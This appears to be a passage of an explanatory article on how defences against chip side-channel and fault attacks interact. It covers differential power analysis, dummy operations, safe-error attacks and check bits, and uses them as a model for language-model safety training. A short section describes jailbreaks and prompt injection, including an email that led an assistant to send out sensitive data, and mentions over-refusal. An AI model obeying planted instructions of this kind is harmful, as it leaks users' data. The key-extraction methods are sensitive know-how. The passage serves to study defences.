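# Countermeasure interactions in secure hardware as a model for language-model safety training

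## Attacks on chips, attacks on language models, and how defences interact

Bank cards, passports and car keys contain secure chips, which store a secret key and use it to encrypt or sign data. Since the 1990s, researchers have extracted these secret keys by measuring or disturbing a chip while it works, without breaking the underlying mathematics. Manufacturers responded with countermeasures, which are changes to the chip that are each meant to stop one specific kind of attack. Some of these countermeasures made a different attack easier.

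Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, also add defences against particular attacks. It is an open question whether experience with chips can help predict how those defences affect a model's other weaknesses, and asking it properly requires some knowledge of both fields.

### How a correct cipher leaks its key

A cipher scrambles data under a secret key. Cryptographers judge it by its inputs and outputs: someone who sees any practical amount of scrambled data should learn nothing useful about the key. This analysis leaves out another output, the current a chip draws while running the cipher. Transistors consume power when they switch, and which of them switch depends on the data. *Exploiting Load/Store Leakage of Sparse Vectors for Key Recovery in HQC* (2026) describes two simple models of how power consumption depends on data. In one, consumption rises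 with the number of bits set to one in the current value, so the byte 11110000 draws more power than 00010000. In the other, it rises with the number of bits that change between one value and the next. In both models, the chip can compute correctly while its power consumption varies with the secret.

Power analysis means inferring the key from such measurements. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) described a version that works even when the effect of a single bit is smaller than the noise. The attacker records traces of the chip's power consumption during many operations, guesses a small piece of the key, and uses the guess to predict one bit of a value inside the cipher for each trace. The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by the predicted bit, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is more or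 less random and the difference shrinks towards zero. A right guess separates the traces where the bit was 1 from those where it was 0, so a difference remains at the moments when the chip handles that bit.

The attack needs little computation because it recovers the key in pieces. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated it on the Data Encryption Standard, an older cipher, where it recovers 48 bits of the key in eight six-bit pieces. Each piece has 64 possible values, so the attack takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, compared with about 280 trillion for guessing all 48 bits at once.

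The averaging also explains why engineers measure resistance in traces. Noise unrelated to the guess falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of traces, while the effect of the bit stays the same size. If a designer halves the signal, the attacker needs roughly four times as many traces. Shielding and added noise never reduce the signal to zero, so a design is safe only in the sense that an attack needs an impractical number of traces. That number also depends on the attack. Kocher and colleagues mention a refined method that needed fewer than 15 traces on most smart cards. Trace counts are therefore comparable between designs only when the attack and the noise are the same. In *Can knowledge regarding the presence of countermeasures against fault attacks simplify power attacks...?*, Regazzoni, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2008) used them this way to compare versions of one circuit.

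Masking is the main defence. The chip splits each secret value into random shares and computes on the shares, so that no single share reveals the value. For a one-bit secret, the chip draws a random bit as share 1 and sets share 2 so that secret = share 1 XOR share 2. (XOR, "exclusive or", gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.)

| Secret | Share 1 | Share 2 | Ones in the two shares |
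|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a given secret, its two rows are equally likely. Each share is 0 half the time whatever the secret is, so measuring one share alone gives the attacker no information about the secret. The average number of ones is also 1 in both cases. Only the spread differs, because the count is either 0 or 2 when the secret is 0 and always 1 when the secret is 1. An attacker therefore has to combine measurements of both shares, or estimate a spread instead of an average, and noise makes such estimates much less accurate. *Masking vs. Multiparty Computation*, by Grosso, Standaert and Faust, describes the number of traces needed as exponential in the number of shares, with the variance of the noise as the base. Extra shares therefore add little protection on a chip with hardly any noise. The guarantee also depends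 on uniform random bits and a careful implementation, because a circuit that briefly mixes two shares undoes the split.

### Faults and redundancy

Unlike power analysis, which is passive, fault injection is an active attack. The attacker disturbs the chip while it computes, using the supply voltage, the clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, and learns about the secret from how the chip reacts. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a beginner's introduction to the subject, traces the threat that fault injection poses to encryption back to a theoretical model of 1997. Designers now have to plan for both kinds of attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) points to a 2026 document from SAE, the automotive standards body, that surveys the two together and lists countermeasures for vehicle electronics.

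Chips usually defend against faults through redundancy, repeating a computation or carrying extra check bits to detect errors. The smallest such check is a single parity bit. The byte 10110010 contains four ones, so the chip stores a 0 beside it to keep the total even. If a fault flips one bit, the total becomes odd and the check fails, but if it flips two, the total stays even and the check passes. Regazzoni and colleagues describe a scheme with one parity bit per byte for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), today's standard cipher for bulk data. The scheme catches every error that flips an odd number of bits and many that flip an even number. Running the whole computation twice and comparing the results catches more errors, but takes twice the time or twice the circuit area. When a check fails, the chip typically stops and withholds its output, so the attacker has no faulty result to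 study.

Redundancy that protects against accidents may not protect against deliberate attacks. Breier and Hou note that researchers have successfully attacked "lockstep" processors, in which two cores run the same program and the hardware compares their results, even though these processors held the strictest automotive safety certification. An attacker can try to cause the same error in both copies of a computation, which accidents seldom do.

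An attacker can learn key bits from a chip even when a check catches every wrong output. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described an attack in which key bits leak only through whether the device still gives a correct answer after a fault. Suppose a chip computes everything twice, and a fault forces one internal bit to 0 during one of the runs. The attacker can then work out the bit's original value from the chip's response. If the bit was 1, the two results differ and the chip returns an error. If the bit was already 0, the fault changes nothing and the chip returns the correct answer.

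A fault that leaves the output correct is an ineffective fault, or safe error. (Some specialists keep "safe error" for the case where the fault changes a value that the chip then never uses.)

In 2018, Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues showed in *SIFA* that an attacker only needs a fault that alters some values more often than others. The danger had looked remote for years because forcing a chosen bit to 0 on demand is difficult. For example, a fault might turn a 1 into a 0 half the time and never alter a 0. If both values are equally common before the fault, the bit is 0 in two thirds of the runs that produce a correct output. Over enough runs, this bias becomes visible and helps the attacker identify the right key guess. Suppressing faulty outputs doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack uses only correct ones. Dobraunig and colleagues carried it out on software versions of AES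 and on a dedicated hardware unit, all protected by the compute-twice defence.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and where a defence sits

Developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on chosen examples) so that it refuses certain requests. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the harm falls on third parties or on the company that runs the model.

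In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and these divert it from the user's task. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls prompt injection "indirect" when the attacker owns or supplies the material, and "direct" when the attacker is the user. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

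A defence against jailbreaks has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, while a defence against prompt injection has to separate the user's instructions from everyone else's. A planted instruction may look harmless, because forwarding a document, for example, is an ordinary request. A model that refuses every dangerous question could therefore still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

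Researchers usually report a model's resistance as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Like a trace count, this rate depends on the attacker. Chhabra and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that reached a 50% success rate against eight defences built to stop indirect injection.

A defence can sit in the model's weights, in its prompt, or in a separate filter. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour. Defence training adjusts them by fine-tuning on examples of an attack paired with the wanted response. The adjustment can also change how the model responds to other inputs, so side effects are most likely with this kind of defence. A defence in the prompt is text, either standing instructions or markers that label outside material as data. The operator can delete this text to restore the old behaviour, but the same model also processes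 the attacker's text and may follow it instead.

A filter is a separate program, often another model, that inspects a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. It doesn't change the language model's weights, so its side effects come from what it blocks, what it lets through and how it can itself be attacked. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) lists parity, redundancy and fault sensors among the protections against faults in chips, and these divide in a similar way. Parity and redundancy add to the computation that handles the secret, whereas a sensor is separate from that computation and monitors for the disturbance.

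### A scale for interactions

A countermeasure interaction occurs when a defence against one threat increases or reduces exposure to another. The target risk is the one the defence is meant to reduce; any other risk it may change is a non-target risk. By 2001, Kocher and colleagues had blamed many security failures on "unanticipated interactions between components designed by different people". That year, Yen, Kim and colleagues warned in *A Countermeasure Against One Physical Cryptanalysis May Benefit Another Attack* that a defence against one physical attack could help another. In *Interaction between Fault Attack Countermeasures and the Resistance against Power Analysis Attacks*, Breveglieri (2012) still found that the effect of fault defences on power analysis had received little attention.

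There are four possible outcomes for the second threat:

- The defence lowers the exposure, which is a synergy. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, cites work suggesting that one form of masking, which uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, can help against faults as well as power analysis.
- The exposure stays as it was. A check before output is there to stop attacks that study wrong answers. The attack that Yen and Joye described needs only to know whether the answer was correct, and the check does not hide that.
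- The defence raises the exposure, which is a conflict. An attack that was already possible becomes cheaper or works more often. Check bits are an obvious suspect, since they depend on the same data as the bits they guard and their power consumption might add to the signal.
- The defence creates an attack that did not exist before. This is a conflict too, and the case behind the 2001 warning was of this kind.

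A successful attack on a defended chip or model shows only that the defence failed to stop it. Showing that the defence made matters worse requires running the same attack on the same system without the defence and comparing the results. Researchers have since built this comparison into a formal test for conflict and synergy. The comparison can still mislead if the attack nearly always worked on the undefended system, because the success rate then has little room to rise.

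A defence can also make a system less useful, which is a separate problem because it does not by itself help an attacker. Duplicate computation makes a chip slower or larger, and masking uses random bits and takes time. A heavily defended model may refuse or block harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. These drawbacks can be serious enough to make a defence impractical.

False alarms become a security matter when an attacker can provoke them. Dobraunig and colleagues discuss chips that disable themselves after a certain number of faults. An unstable power supply could trigger that mechanism in normal use, and the owner would lose a working device. If a stranger can trigger it on purpose, the defence gives them a way to disable the chip, and the case belongs at the fourth step of the scale. The same would be true of a filter that halts an AI agent at every suspicious email, if anyone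 can email the agent.

In both fields, people build defences against one attack and then discover others. Hardware research is useful beyond this comparison only if its mechanisms also operate in language models or its testing methods carry over to them. The mechanisms seem harder to transfer. Engineers can often identify the part of a chip responsible for a vulnerability, such as a check bit whose current depends on the secret. Defence training changes weights that the model uses for every other task instead of adding a separate part, and a change in vulnerability may show up only as a difference in attack success rates. The testing methods could still carry over, because running an attack with and without a defence doesn't require knowing why the two interact.

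## Dummy operations that hide power use but expose key bits to faults

The 2001 warning concerned a defence for public-key cryptography, in which a chip uses its secret key to sign messages or to agree on a shared key with another device. In the elliptic-curve version, the secret key is a large whole number d, and the calculation starts from a public point P on a curve. Two points on the curve can be added to get a third, so the chip can compute dP, the sum of d copies of P. If the curve is well chosen, an ordinary computer cannot practically recover d from P and dP.

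A typical d has 256 binary digits, so adding P one copy at a time would take far too long. Double-and-add is a faster method that reads the bits of d from left to right. The leading bit is always 1, so the running value starts at P. For each further bit, the chip doubles the running value, then adds P if the bit is 1. Take d = 13, which is 1101 in binary. The second bit is 1, so the chip doubles P to 2P and adds P to get 3P. The third bit is 0, so it only doubles 3P to 6P. The last bit is 1, so it doubles 6P to 12P and adds P to get 13P.

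Doubling and addition use different arithmetic and can look different in a power trace. For this key the trace shows double, add, double, double, add. A doubling followed by an addition means 1 and a doubling on its own means 0, so the attacker reads off 1, 0, 1. This attack, called simple power analysis, can work with a single trace, while the differential method of Kocher and colleagues averages many.

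Coron (1999), in *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis for Elliptic Curve Cryptosystems*, proposed a simple remedy, now known as double-and-add-always. The chip performs an addition after every doubling. If the bit is 1, it keeps the sum. If the bit is 0, it discards the sum and continues from the doubled value. An operation whose result the chip discards is a dummy operation. Every four-bit key now produces the same sequence of three doublings and three additions. This method is slower, because it always takes 2 operations per bit, whereas ordinary double-and-add averages 1.5 because about half the bits of a random key are 0.

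Coron also showed that differential power analysis still works on the modified algorithm. The chip computes 4P only if the second bit of d is 0. An attacker can find that bit by sending the chip many different points and testing whether its power consumption correlates with 4P, then find the remaining bits one at a time. Coron proposed randomising the calculation to prevent this, but warned that other attacks might still succeed.

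### Recovering a four-bit key

A fault attacker can exploit the discarded additions. Suppose an attacker can cause a fault that always hits the chosen addition, always changes its result and disturbs nothing else. The chip computes 13P three times with the same key, and the attacker spoils a different addition each time.

| Key bit | After doubling | After addition | Value kept | Output after a fault in this addition |
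|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2P | 3P | 3P | wrong |
| 0 | 6P | 7P | 6P | correct |
| 1 | 12P | 13P | 13P | wrong |

A wrong output means the chip used the sum, so the bit is 1, while a correct output means it discarded the sum, so the bit is 0. The three runs give 1, 0, 1, and with the leading 1 the attacker has the whole key. A 256-bit key would take 255 runs.

Real faults give less reliable results. A fault that misses its target leaves the output correct, so a 1 looks like a 0, while a fault that hits a neighbouring doubling makes the output wrong whatever the bit is.

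A check before output doesn't help here either. *State-of-the-art of secure ECC implementations*, a 2010 survey of elliptic-curve attacks and defences by Fan, Guo and colleagues, even marks two such checks as helping this attack, presumably because they reveal whether the fault affected the result.

In ordinary double-and-add, every operation contributes to the result. A fault in any of them makes the output wrong, so an attacker learns nothing about the key from whether the output is correct. The attack works only because the defence inserts dummy additions.

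The chip may still be safer with the defence. Without it, an attacker could read the key from one power trace without disturbing the chip, whereas the same attacker now needs hundreds of well-placed faults. But a designer who tests only against power analysis will not discover that the defence exposes key bits to faults.

### The origin of the attack

Yen and colleagues described the attack for RSA, an older public-key system in which the corresponding calculation is modular exponentiation. The chip squares and multiplies numbers instead of doubling and adding points, and the defence inserts dummy multiplications. They noted that almost all their findings also apply to elliptic curves.

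Yen and Joye's earlier attack, which introduced the idea, needs a temporary memory fault at a well-controlled place and time. The 2001 version works with any random arithmetic error during the dummy operation and takes little computation. *The Montgomery Powering Ladder* (Joye and Yen, 2003) adds that the defence makes the fault easier to time, because every bit now takes equally long to process and an attacker can predict when each multiplication will happen.

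Yen and colleagues believed they were the first to warn explicitly that a defence "may benefit another physical attack tremendously". Their example supports the warning well because the argument follows from the algorithm and doesn't depend on a particular chip. One example could not show how often other defences would behave like this.

### The same flaw in later defences

Dummy operations reappeared in other forms, including the atomic block, which Chevallier-Mames, Ciet and Joye introduced to avoid the extra computation of whole dummy point additions. A point doubling and a point addition each consist of many small multiplications, additions and subtractions. The designer rewrites both as repetitions of one fixed pattern, so that a power trace shows only a row of identical blocks. If the real calculation doesn't need every slot in a block, the designer fills the unused slots with dummy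 steps.

Fouque, Guilley and colleagues showed that these small dummy steps also leak information in *Safe-Errors on SPA Protected implementations with the Atomicity Technique* (2015). If a fault in a suspected dummy step leaves the output correct, the attacker learns whether the block belonged to a doubling or an addition, which reveals a bit of the secret.

They attacked ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme in which the multiplier is a nonce, a fresh secret number for each signature, rather than the long-term key. An attacker therefore can't collect a nonce's bits over several runs. But an equation links each nonce to the key, and a few known bits from each of many nonces are enough to calculate the key.

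Fouque and colleagues kept the dummy steps but made their results checkable. For instance, the steps add up a random number and the chip checks the total at the end, so it now detects a fault in a dummy step. This hides the secret fully only if the chip reacts the same way to a fault in a real step. Otherwise the attacker can still tell a blocked output from a wrong one.

Russon's 2020 paper *Exploiting dummy codes in Elliptic Curve Cryptography implementations* found the problem in widely used software. It examined OpenSSL and its derivatives BoringSSL and LibreSSL, which process several bits of the nonce at a time and look up a precomputed multiple of the base point to add. When all the bits in a group are 0, there is nothing to add, but the code performs an addition anyway and discards the result to keep its behaviour regular. In OpenSSL's code for one common curve, a signature that stays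 valid after a fault in the last addition shows that the first five bits of the nonce were 0.

Russon simulated the faults by altering the software. Over 100 tests, recovering the private key took an average of 55 valid signatures out of 1,764 attempts. This fits the explanation, because five given bits are all 0 in one case out of 32, and 1,764 divided by 32 is about 55. The smallest number of valid signatures in any test was 52, and 52 × 5 = 260 bits, just more than the 256 bits of the key.

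These results are weak evidence of how easily a physical attack would succeed, because the simulated fault never missed. A fault that misses also leaves a valid signature, but that signature reveals nothing about the nonce, and Russon notes that the key calculation fails if it includes such a signature. If 3% of the faults had missed, about 53 of the 1,764 signatures would have been valid because of the miss, nearly as many as the useful ones. OpenSSL didn't regard the finding as a vulnerability, since its threat model excludes physical faults. That is reasonable for a server in a locked room, but the same library also runs on small devices that an attacker can hold.

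CSIDH is a newer key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers. Its secret key determines how many steps of each type the chip takes between curves, so constant-time versions add dummy steps until the total is the same for every key. *Practical Fault Injection Attacks on Constant Time CSIDH and Mitigation Techniques* (2024) reports a prototype attack on a real microcontroller that recovers the full long-term key by disturbing the supply voltage. In *Hardened CTIDH*, Banegas, Hellenbrand and Saldanha (2025) removed dummy operations from a faster descendant of CSIDH, 24 years after the original warning.

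### Algorithms that use every result

A more thorough remedy is an algorithm that follows the same sequence for every key and has no results to discard. Joye and Yen proposed the Montgomery ladder, which Peter Montgomery had developed to speed up elliptic-curve calculations. The ladder keeps two running values that always differ by P. For every bit it adds the two together and doubles one of them, and the bit decides which one it doubles. For d = 13:

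| Key bit | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | P | 2P |
| 1 | P + 2P = 3P | 2 × 2P = 4P |
| 0 | 2 × 3P = 6P | 3P + 4P = 7P |
| 1 | 6P + 7P = 13P | 2 × 7P = 14P |

The first value at the end is the answer. A power trace shows one addition and one doubling per bit, as with double-and-add-always, and the amount of computation is the same. In the second row, the 0 bit no longer produces a discarded result, because the chip needs both 6P and 7P to compute 13P. A fault in either value spoils the output, and the attacker learns nothing from that.

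Joye and Yen conclude that any fault in the ladder's arithmetic leads to a wrong result, but the last step is an exception because the chip never uses 14P. The unused value comes from the addition if the last bit is 0 and from the doubling if it is 1, so a fault in one of these operations can still reveal the bit. Russon cites work that exploits this against signatures, where the last few additions are all dummies if the nonce ends in a run of zeros. Losing a bit or two of a fixed key hardly matters, but in ECDSA a few nonce bits per signature can be enough to recover the key. Fan and colleagues describe a check that the two values still differ by P, which helps because it covers the unused value too and gives the same error for a fault in either value.

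CSIDH can also be computed without dummy operations. *Stronger and Faster Side-Channel Protections for CSIDH* (2019) proposes keys whose entries, in the simplest version, are all +1 or −1. The chip then always takes one real step of each type, and the key decides only the direction. Early versions without dummies ran at roughly half the speed of the fastest versions with them, which helps explain why designers kept using dummies.

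Coron's differential attack also works on the ladder, just as it does on double-and-add-always, so the chip still has to randomise its calculation. If it randomises the multiplier itself, the bits change from run to run. Joye and Yen point out that this defence against power analysis can also make safe-error attacks much harder on designs that do have dummies.

Memory faults are also a problem for the basic ladder. A multiplication routine reads one of its two inputs piece by piece and then writes the product over one of them. If a fault changes a piece that the routine has already read, the error survives unless the product overwrites that input. In the basic ladder, the key bit decides which input the product overwrites, so whether the error reaches the output again depends on the bit. Joye and Yen fixed this without adding multiplications by changing the order of the inputs so that the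 product never overwrites the one read in pieces.

A popular way to speed up the ladder is to use only a point's x coordinate and leave out y. Fan and colleagues list this version as a defence against faults that flip the sign of y, but they also mark it as helping a different fault attack. Without y, the formulas work equally well on a second curve, the "twist" of the first, and a random change to x moves the point onto the twist about half the time. Many strong curves have a weak twist, on which an attacker can recover the secret number. Designers can avoid this by choosing a curve whose twist is also strong, or by keeping y in the calculation and giving up some speed.

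## Error-detecting circuits that make power analysis easier

Dummy operations protect against power analysis but help an attacker who injects faults. Check bits, which protect against faults, can make power analysis easier because their power consumption depends on the secret data they check. An attacker who only measures power consumption may therefore recover the key sooner from a chip with error detection than from one without it.

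Most research on this effect concerns the AES substitution box, or S-box, which replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. At the start of an encryption, the chip XORs each message byte with a key byte and passes the result through the S-box. The output is a good target for power analysis because it depends on a single key byte, so an attacker has only 256 guesses to test, and a wrong guess produces predicted outputs that bear little relation to the real ones.

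### One S-box with and without check bits

For their 2008 study, Regazzoni and colleagues designed a plain AES S-box and three versions with error detection. One version has a parity bit. The other two use the remainder, or residue, after dividing the byte by 3 or by 7, which takes two or three check bits respectively. The byte 10110010, for example, is 178 in decimal and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so its check bits are 01. Each protected circuit tests the check bits of the S-box's input byte, produces new ones for the output byte, and tests those too.

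The attack was correlation power analysis, a stronger variant of the differential method that uses all eight output bits at once. For each guess at the key byte, the attacker works out the S-box output for every message, counts the 1s in it, and calculates the correlation between these counts and the recorded current. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship. With few traces, a wrong guess can have the highest correlation by chance, but the right guess stands out as the attacker collects more traces.

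Regazzoni and colleagues simulated the current at the level of individual transistors and added random noise like that of a measuring instrument.

| Circuit | Check bits | Traces before the right key stood out |
|---|---|---|
| No error detection | 0 | about 160 |
| Parity | 1 | about 130 |
| Remainder modulo 3 | 2 | about 100 |

They concluded that more check bits make the attack easier. This trend has three data points, because they gave no trace count for the modulo-7 version.

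They also tested whether the attacker has to know about the defence. They attacked the modulo-3 circuit twice, once including the check bits in the count of ones and once counting only the eight data bits. Both times, the key stood out soon after 100 traces. Knowing about the check bits helped slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a manufacturer would gain little by keeping the scheme secret.

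The year before, Regazzoni, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2007), in *Power Attacks Resistance of Cryptographic S-boxes with added Error Detection Circuits*, had repeated a similar attack for every possible key at a fixed noise level. Adding a parity bit raised the average number of keys found from 35 to 51 out of 256 for AES. For an S-box from Kasumi, a cipher used in mobile phone networks, it rose from 63 to 87 out of 128. (The paper labels these figures "key bits", but the totals match the numbers of possible keys.)

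They also varied the noise. The attack found every key when there was very little noise, with or without parity, and found none when there was a lot. Parity helped the attacker only between these extremes, so a test at either extreme would not have revealed the conflict.

An attacker can also target the parity bit itself. When Regazzoni and colleagues predicted a single bit, as in the original differential attack, the parity bit gave as strong a signal as any data bit. A designer who hides the eight data bits from power analysis therefore has to hide the parity bit too.

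### How much signal a check bit adds

A simple model shows how much of this the check bits themselves can explain. In this model, the current rises with the number of ones in the S-box output, plus noise. The attacker's signal is how much that number varies from one message to the next, measured as its variance. A bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4, so the number of ones in a random byte has a variance of 8 × 1/4 = 2.

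An even-parity bit rounds every odd count up to the next even number:

| Ones in the byte | Number of such bytes | Parity bit | Ones including the parity bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 56 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The 128 bytes with a parity bit of 0 contain four ones on average, and so do the 128 bytes with a parity bit of 1. So the parity bit is uncorrelated with the number of ones in the byte, even though that number determines it. Their variances therefore add, giving a total variance of 2 + 1/4 = 2.25.

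An attacker who includes the parity bit in the prediction has 12.5% more signal variance against the same noise. When noise is high, the number of traces needed is inversely proportional to that variance, so 160 traces would become about 142. For an attacker who counts only the data bits, the parity bit adds a little noise, so the attack should become slightly harder.

Before simulating the circuit, Regazzoni and colleagues ran a quicker, noise-free test that only counted ones, and its results roughly agree with this model. The correlation was 1 for an attacker who knew about the check bits and at least 0.95 for one who did not. The model gives √(2/2.25), or about 0.94, for an attacker unaware of a parity bit.

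The circuit simulation doesn't fit the model nearly as well. The two check bits of a modulo-3 remainder are never both 1, so they add a variance of only about 0.22, slightly less than a parity bit adds. The model therefore predicts about 144 traces for that circuit, but the simulation gave 100. The model also predicts no gain for the unaware attacker.

Regazzoni and colleagues explain the unaware attacker's gain by noting that check bits depend on the bits under attack and so are not random noise. This is true but not enough to explain the gain, because a correlation attack on the count of ones benefits only from current that rises or falls with the count, and a parity bit's current does neither on average.

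The rest of the error-detection circuit could account for the difference, although the study did not test this. Each S-box output bit now feeds the checking logic as well as the register that stores it, so its wire drives more transistors and draws more current when it switches. The data bits would then give a stronger signal, which helps every attacker, informed or not. The number of traces an attack needs falls with the square of the signal's strength, so an 11% stronger signal per data bit would reduce it from 160 to 130, and a 26% stronger signal would reduce it to 100. Logic that checks remainders is also likely to be more complex than a parity check, which would fit the order of the results.

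The circuits could also differ for reasons unrelated to error detection. In the 2007 study, design software generated each S-box from a description of its function, and the software may arrange the gates differently when that description includes check bits. Building several versions of each circuit would show how much of the difference comes from the gate arrangement.

All these results come from simulations of a single S-box, with no other part of a chip running alongside it. Regazzoni and colleagues stress the trend in the 2008 trace counts rather than the exact numbers.

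In earlier work, Maingot and Leveugle found that vulnerability to power analysis also depends on the error-detecting code, and that complementary parity can make a circuit more robust at a higher cost. If such a scheme stores the parity bit next to its opposite, exactly one of the two is always 1, so the pair adds no variation to the number of 1s.

### Running every instruction twice

Software can add redundancy without new circuits. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a processor's instructions, can write sensitive instructions twice. If a fault makes the processor skip one copy, the other still runs. Cojocar, Papagiannopoulos and Timmers found in *Instruction Duplication* (2017) that this defence increases leakage, in theory and in measurements, and protects only weakly against faults.

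The leakage increases because the processor handles the same secret value twice, so each trace contains two measurements of it. Cojocar and colleagues used an attack that combines measurements from several moments in a trace. In the ideal case, where both moments leak equally and their noise is independent, averaging the two measurements halves the noise variance. The attacker then needs half as many traces, or a third as many if the program runs each instruction three times.

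Duplicating instructions would weaken a masked program more than an unmasked one. If the program duplicates the instructions that handle every share, halving the noise variance would reduce the number of measurements an attack needs to a quarter with two shares and an eighth with three, under the exponential rule that Grosso, Standaert and Faust give for masking.

To test how well duplication protects against faults, Cojocar and colleagues compiled software AES with and without it and collected 2,000 faulty outputs from each version. They tried to recover the key from random samples of these outputs, repeating the attack 100 times per version. The attack needed slightly fewer faulty outputs against the duplicated version. Faults in that version more often changed exactly four bytes of the result, which is the pattern this attack can use.

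This test starts from faults that have already produced a wrong output, so it doesn't measure how many attempts the duplication stopped. But if a fault turns an instruction into a different one instead of making the processor skip it, the second copy doesn't necessarily repair the damage. In that case, duplication leaves much of the risk it targets in place while raising one it doesn't target.

### Measurements on complete ciphers

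A complete AES circuit normally handles many bytes at once, so an attacker targeting one byte has to find its signal among the others. In a 2012 chapter, Regazzoni, Breveglieri and colleagues noted that designers had mostly judged fault defences by their cost and the share of faults they catch. The chapter describes an experiment on whether added check bits raise the risk from power analysis. Other groups compared a wider range of defences and reached conflicting results.

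*Side-channel Power Analysis of Different Protection Schemes Against Fault Attacks on AES* (Luo, Fei and colleagues, 2014) found that all six kinds of fault protection it tested increased leakage.

Pahlevanzadeh, Dofe and Yu (2016), in *Assessing CPA Resistance of AES with Different Fault Tolerance Mechanisms*, concluded that the effect of redundancy on power analysis depends on the type of redundancy, the part of the cipher it protects and the attacker's power model. They tested three ways of protecting the S-box: a second copy, a circuit that reverses the substitution and compares the result with the original input, and parity. They tracked how high the right value of each key byte ranked among the attacker's guesses as the number of traces grew. The second copy and the reversing circuit made the attack more efficient. Parity made it less efficient, which is the opposite of the 2008 result.

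They attributed the disagreement over parity to the power model. In the 2007 simulation, the register returned to zero after each operation, so counting ones and counting changed bits gave the same number. On a chip that overwrites one value with the next, the two counts differ.

However, the arithmetic of the parity bit is the same under either model. The bit flips exactly when an odd number of data bits change, so its flips are also uncorrelated with the number of changes. An attacker who ignores the parity bit faces slightly more noise, which is consistent with the direction of the 2016 result but probably doesn't account for all of its size.

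The most detailed measurements are in *Influence of Fault-Tolerance Techniques on Power-Analysis Resistance of Cryptographic Design*, by Říha, Miškovský and colleagues. They were interested in devices that must keep working after an accidental fault, and tested five designs on a real programmable chip. One design checks parity in the S-boxes. The others compute everything three times, either in parallel copies or one after another, and take the majority result. For each design they collected 50 sets of traces and recorded how many traces it took to recover the full key.

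| Design | Median traces needed | Width of the middle half of results | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AES | 850 | 175 | |
| Parity check on the S-boxes | 950 | 250 | +12% |
| Three copies of each round's circuit | 900 | 275 | +6% |
| Three copies of the whole cipher | 812 | 150 | −4% |
| Each round run three times | 1,025 | 250 | +21% |
| Whole cipher run three times | 1,037 | 275 | +22% |

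Only one design took fewer traces to attack than plain AES, and only slightly fewer. Říha and colleagues call all the differences statistically insignificant because the differences lie within the spread of the individual results. They note that this contradicts the earlier studies.

Their criterion is stricter than it needs to be, because the median of 50 results is much less uncertain than any single result. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, each median is uncertain by about 20 to 40 traces. The differences for the parallel copies could easily be due to chance, but the extra 100 traces for parity probably are not. Říha and colleagues suggest that the parity checkers act as a noise generator. The arrangement of the circuit on this chip could also be responsible, and they recommend repeating the measurements on other chips.

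The middle half of these results for plain AES spans about a fifth of the median. If the attack in the 2008 simulation varied as much from one set of traces to the next, the drop from 160 to 130 could be chance, but the drop to 100 would be harder to explain that way.

Running three parallel copies of each round did not greatly reduce the number of traces the attack needed. Říha and colleagues had expected the copies to help the attacker, since the same information would appear three times in the power consumption. If all the noise came from the measuring equipment, tripling the signal would cut the number of traces to a ninth. But most of the noise may have come from the cipher itself. The attack recovers one key byte at a time, and the other 15 bytes that the chip processes alongside it hide the signal. Three copies triple the current for those bytes as well, so the ratio of signal to noise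 hardly changes.

The same reasoning could reconcile the measurements with the 2008 result. Regazzoni and colleagues added a fixed amount of outside noise to an isolated S-box, so any extra current that varied with the data helped the attacker. If this is right, a fault defence does the most harm where outside noise is strong compared with the noise from the rest of the cipher. None of these studies varied the two sources of noise separately, so the explanation is untested.

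Running the computation three times in sequence appears to give the best protection in the table, but that may be because of how Říha and colleagues recorded the traces. They took 1,000 samples per trace for every design, so they recorded the tripled computation at a third of the resolution. They acknowledge that an attacker could avoid this by recording only one third of the encryption. They also looked for the strongest change in correlation instead of combining the three repetitions. An attacker who combined them, as Cojocar and colleagues did with duplicated instructions, might need fewer traces than for plain AES.

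In the doctoral thesis *Side-Channel Analysis*, Miškovský (2019) again found that redundancy had no statistically significant effect on resistance to power analysis, and proposed designs that combine redundant copies with masking.

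## Masking and fault attacks on AES and Kyber

A chip that has to withstand both power analysis and fault attacks usually combines masking with redundancy. Designers used to assume that masking would protect against power analysis and duplicate computation would protect against faults, even when the two were combined. In 2018, researchers working on AES showed that masking does not stop one kind of fault attack that it had seemed to rule out. Researchers working on Kyber, a newer encryption method, later described fault attacks that masking makes easier.

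### What correct outputs reveal

The attack on AES is the statistical ineffective fault attack, a 2018 method by Dobraunig and colleagues that uses only outputs that stay correct despite an injected fault. The chip's error check blocks the incorrect outputs, so the attacker sees only correct ones, which come from some internal values more often than from others.

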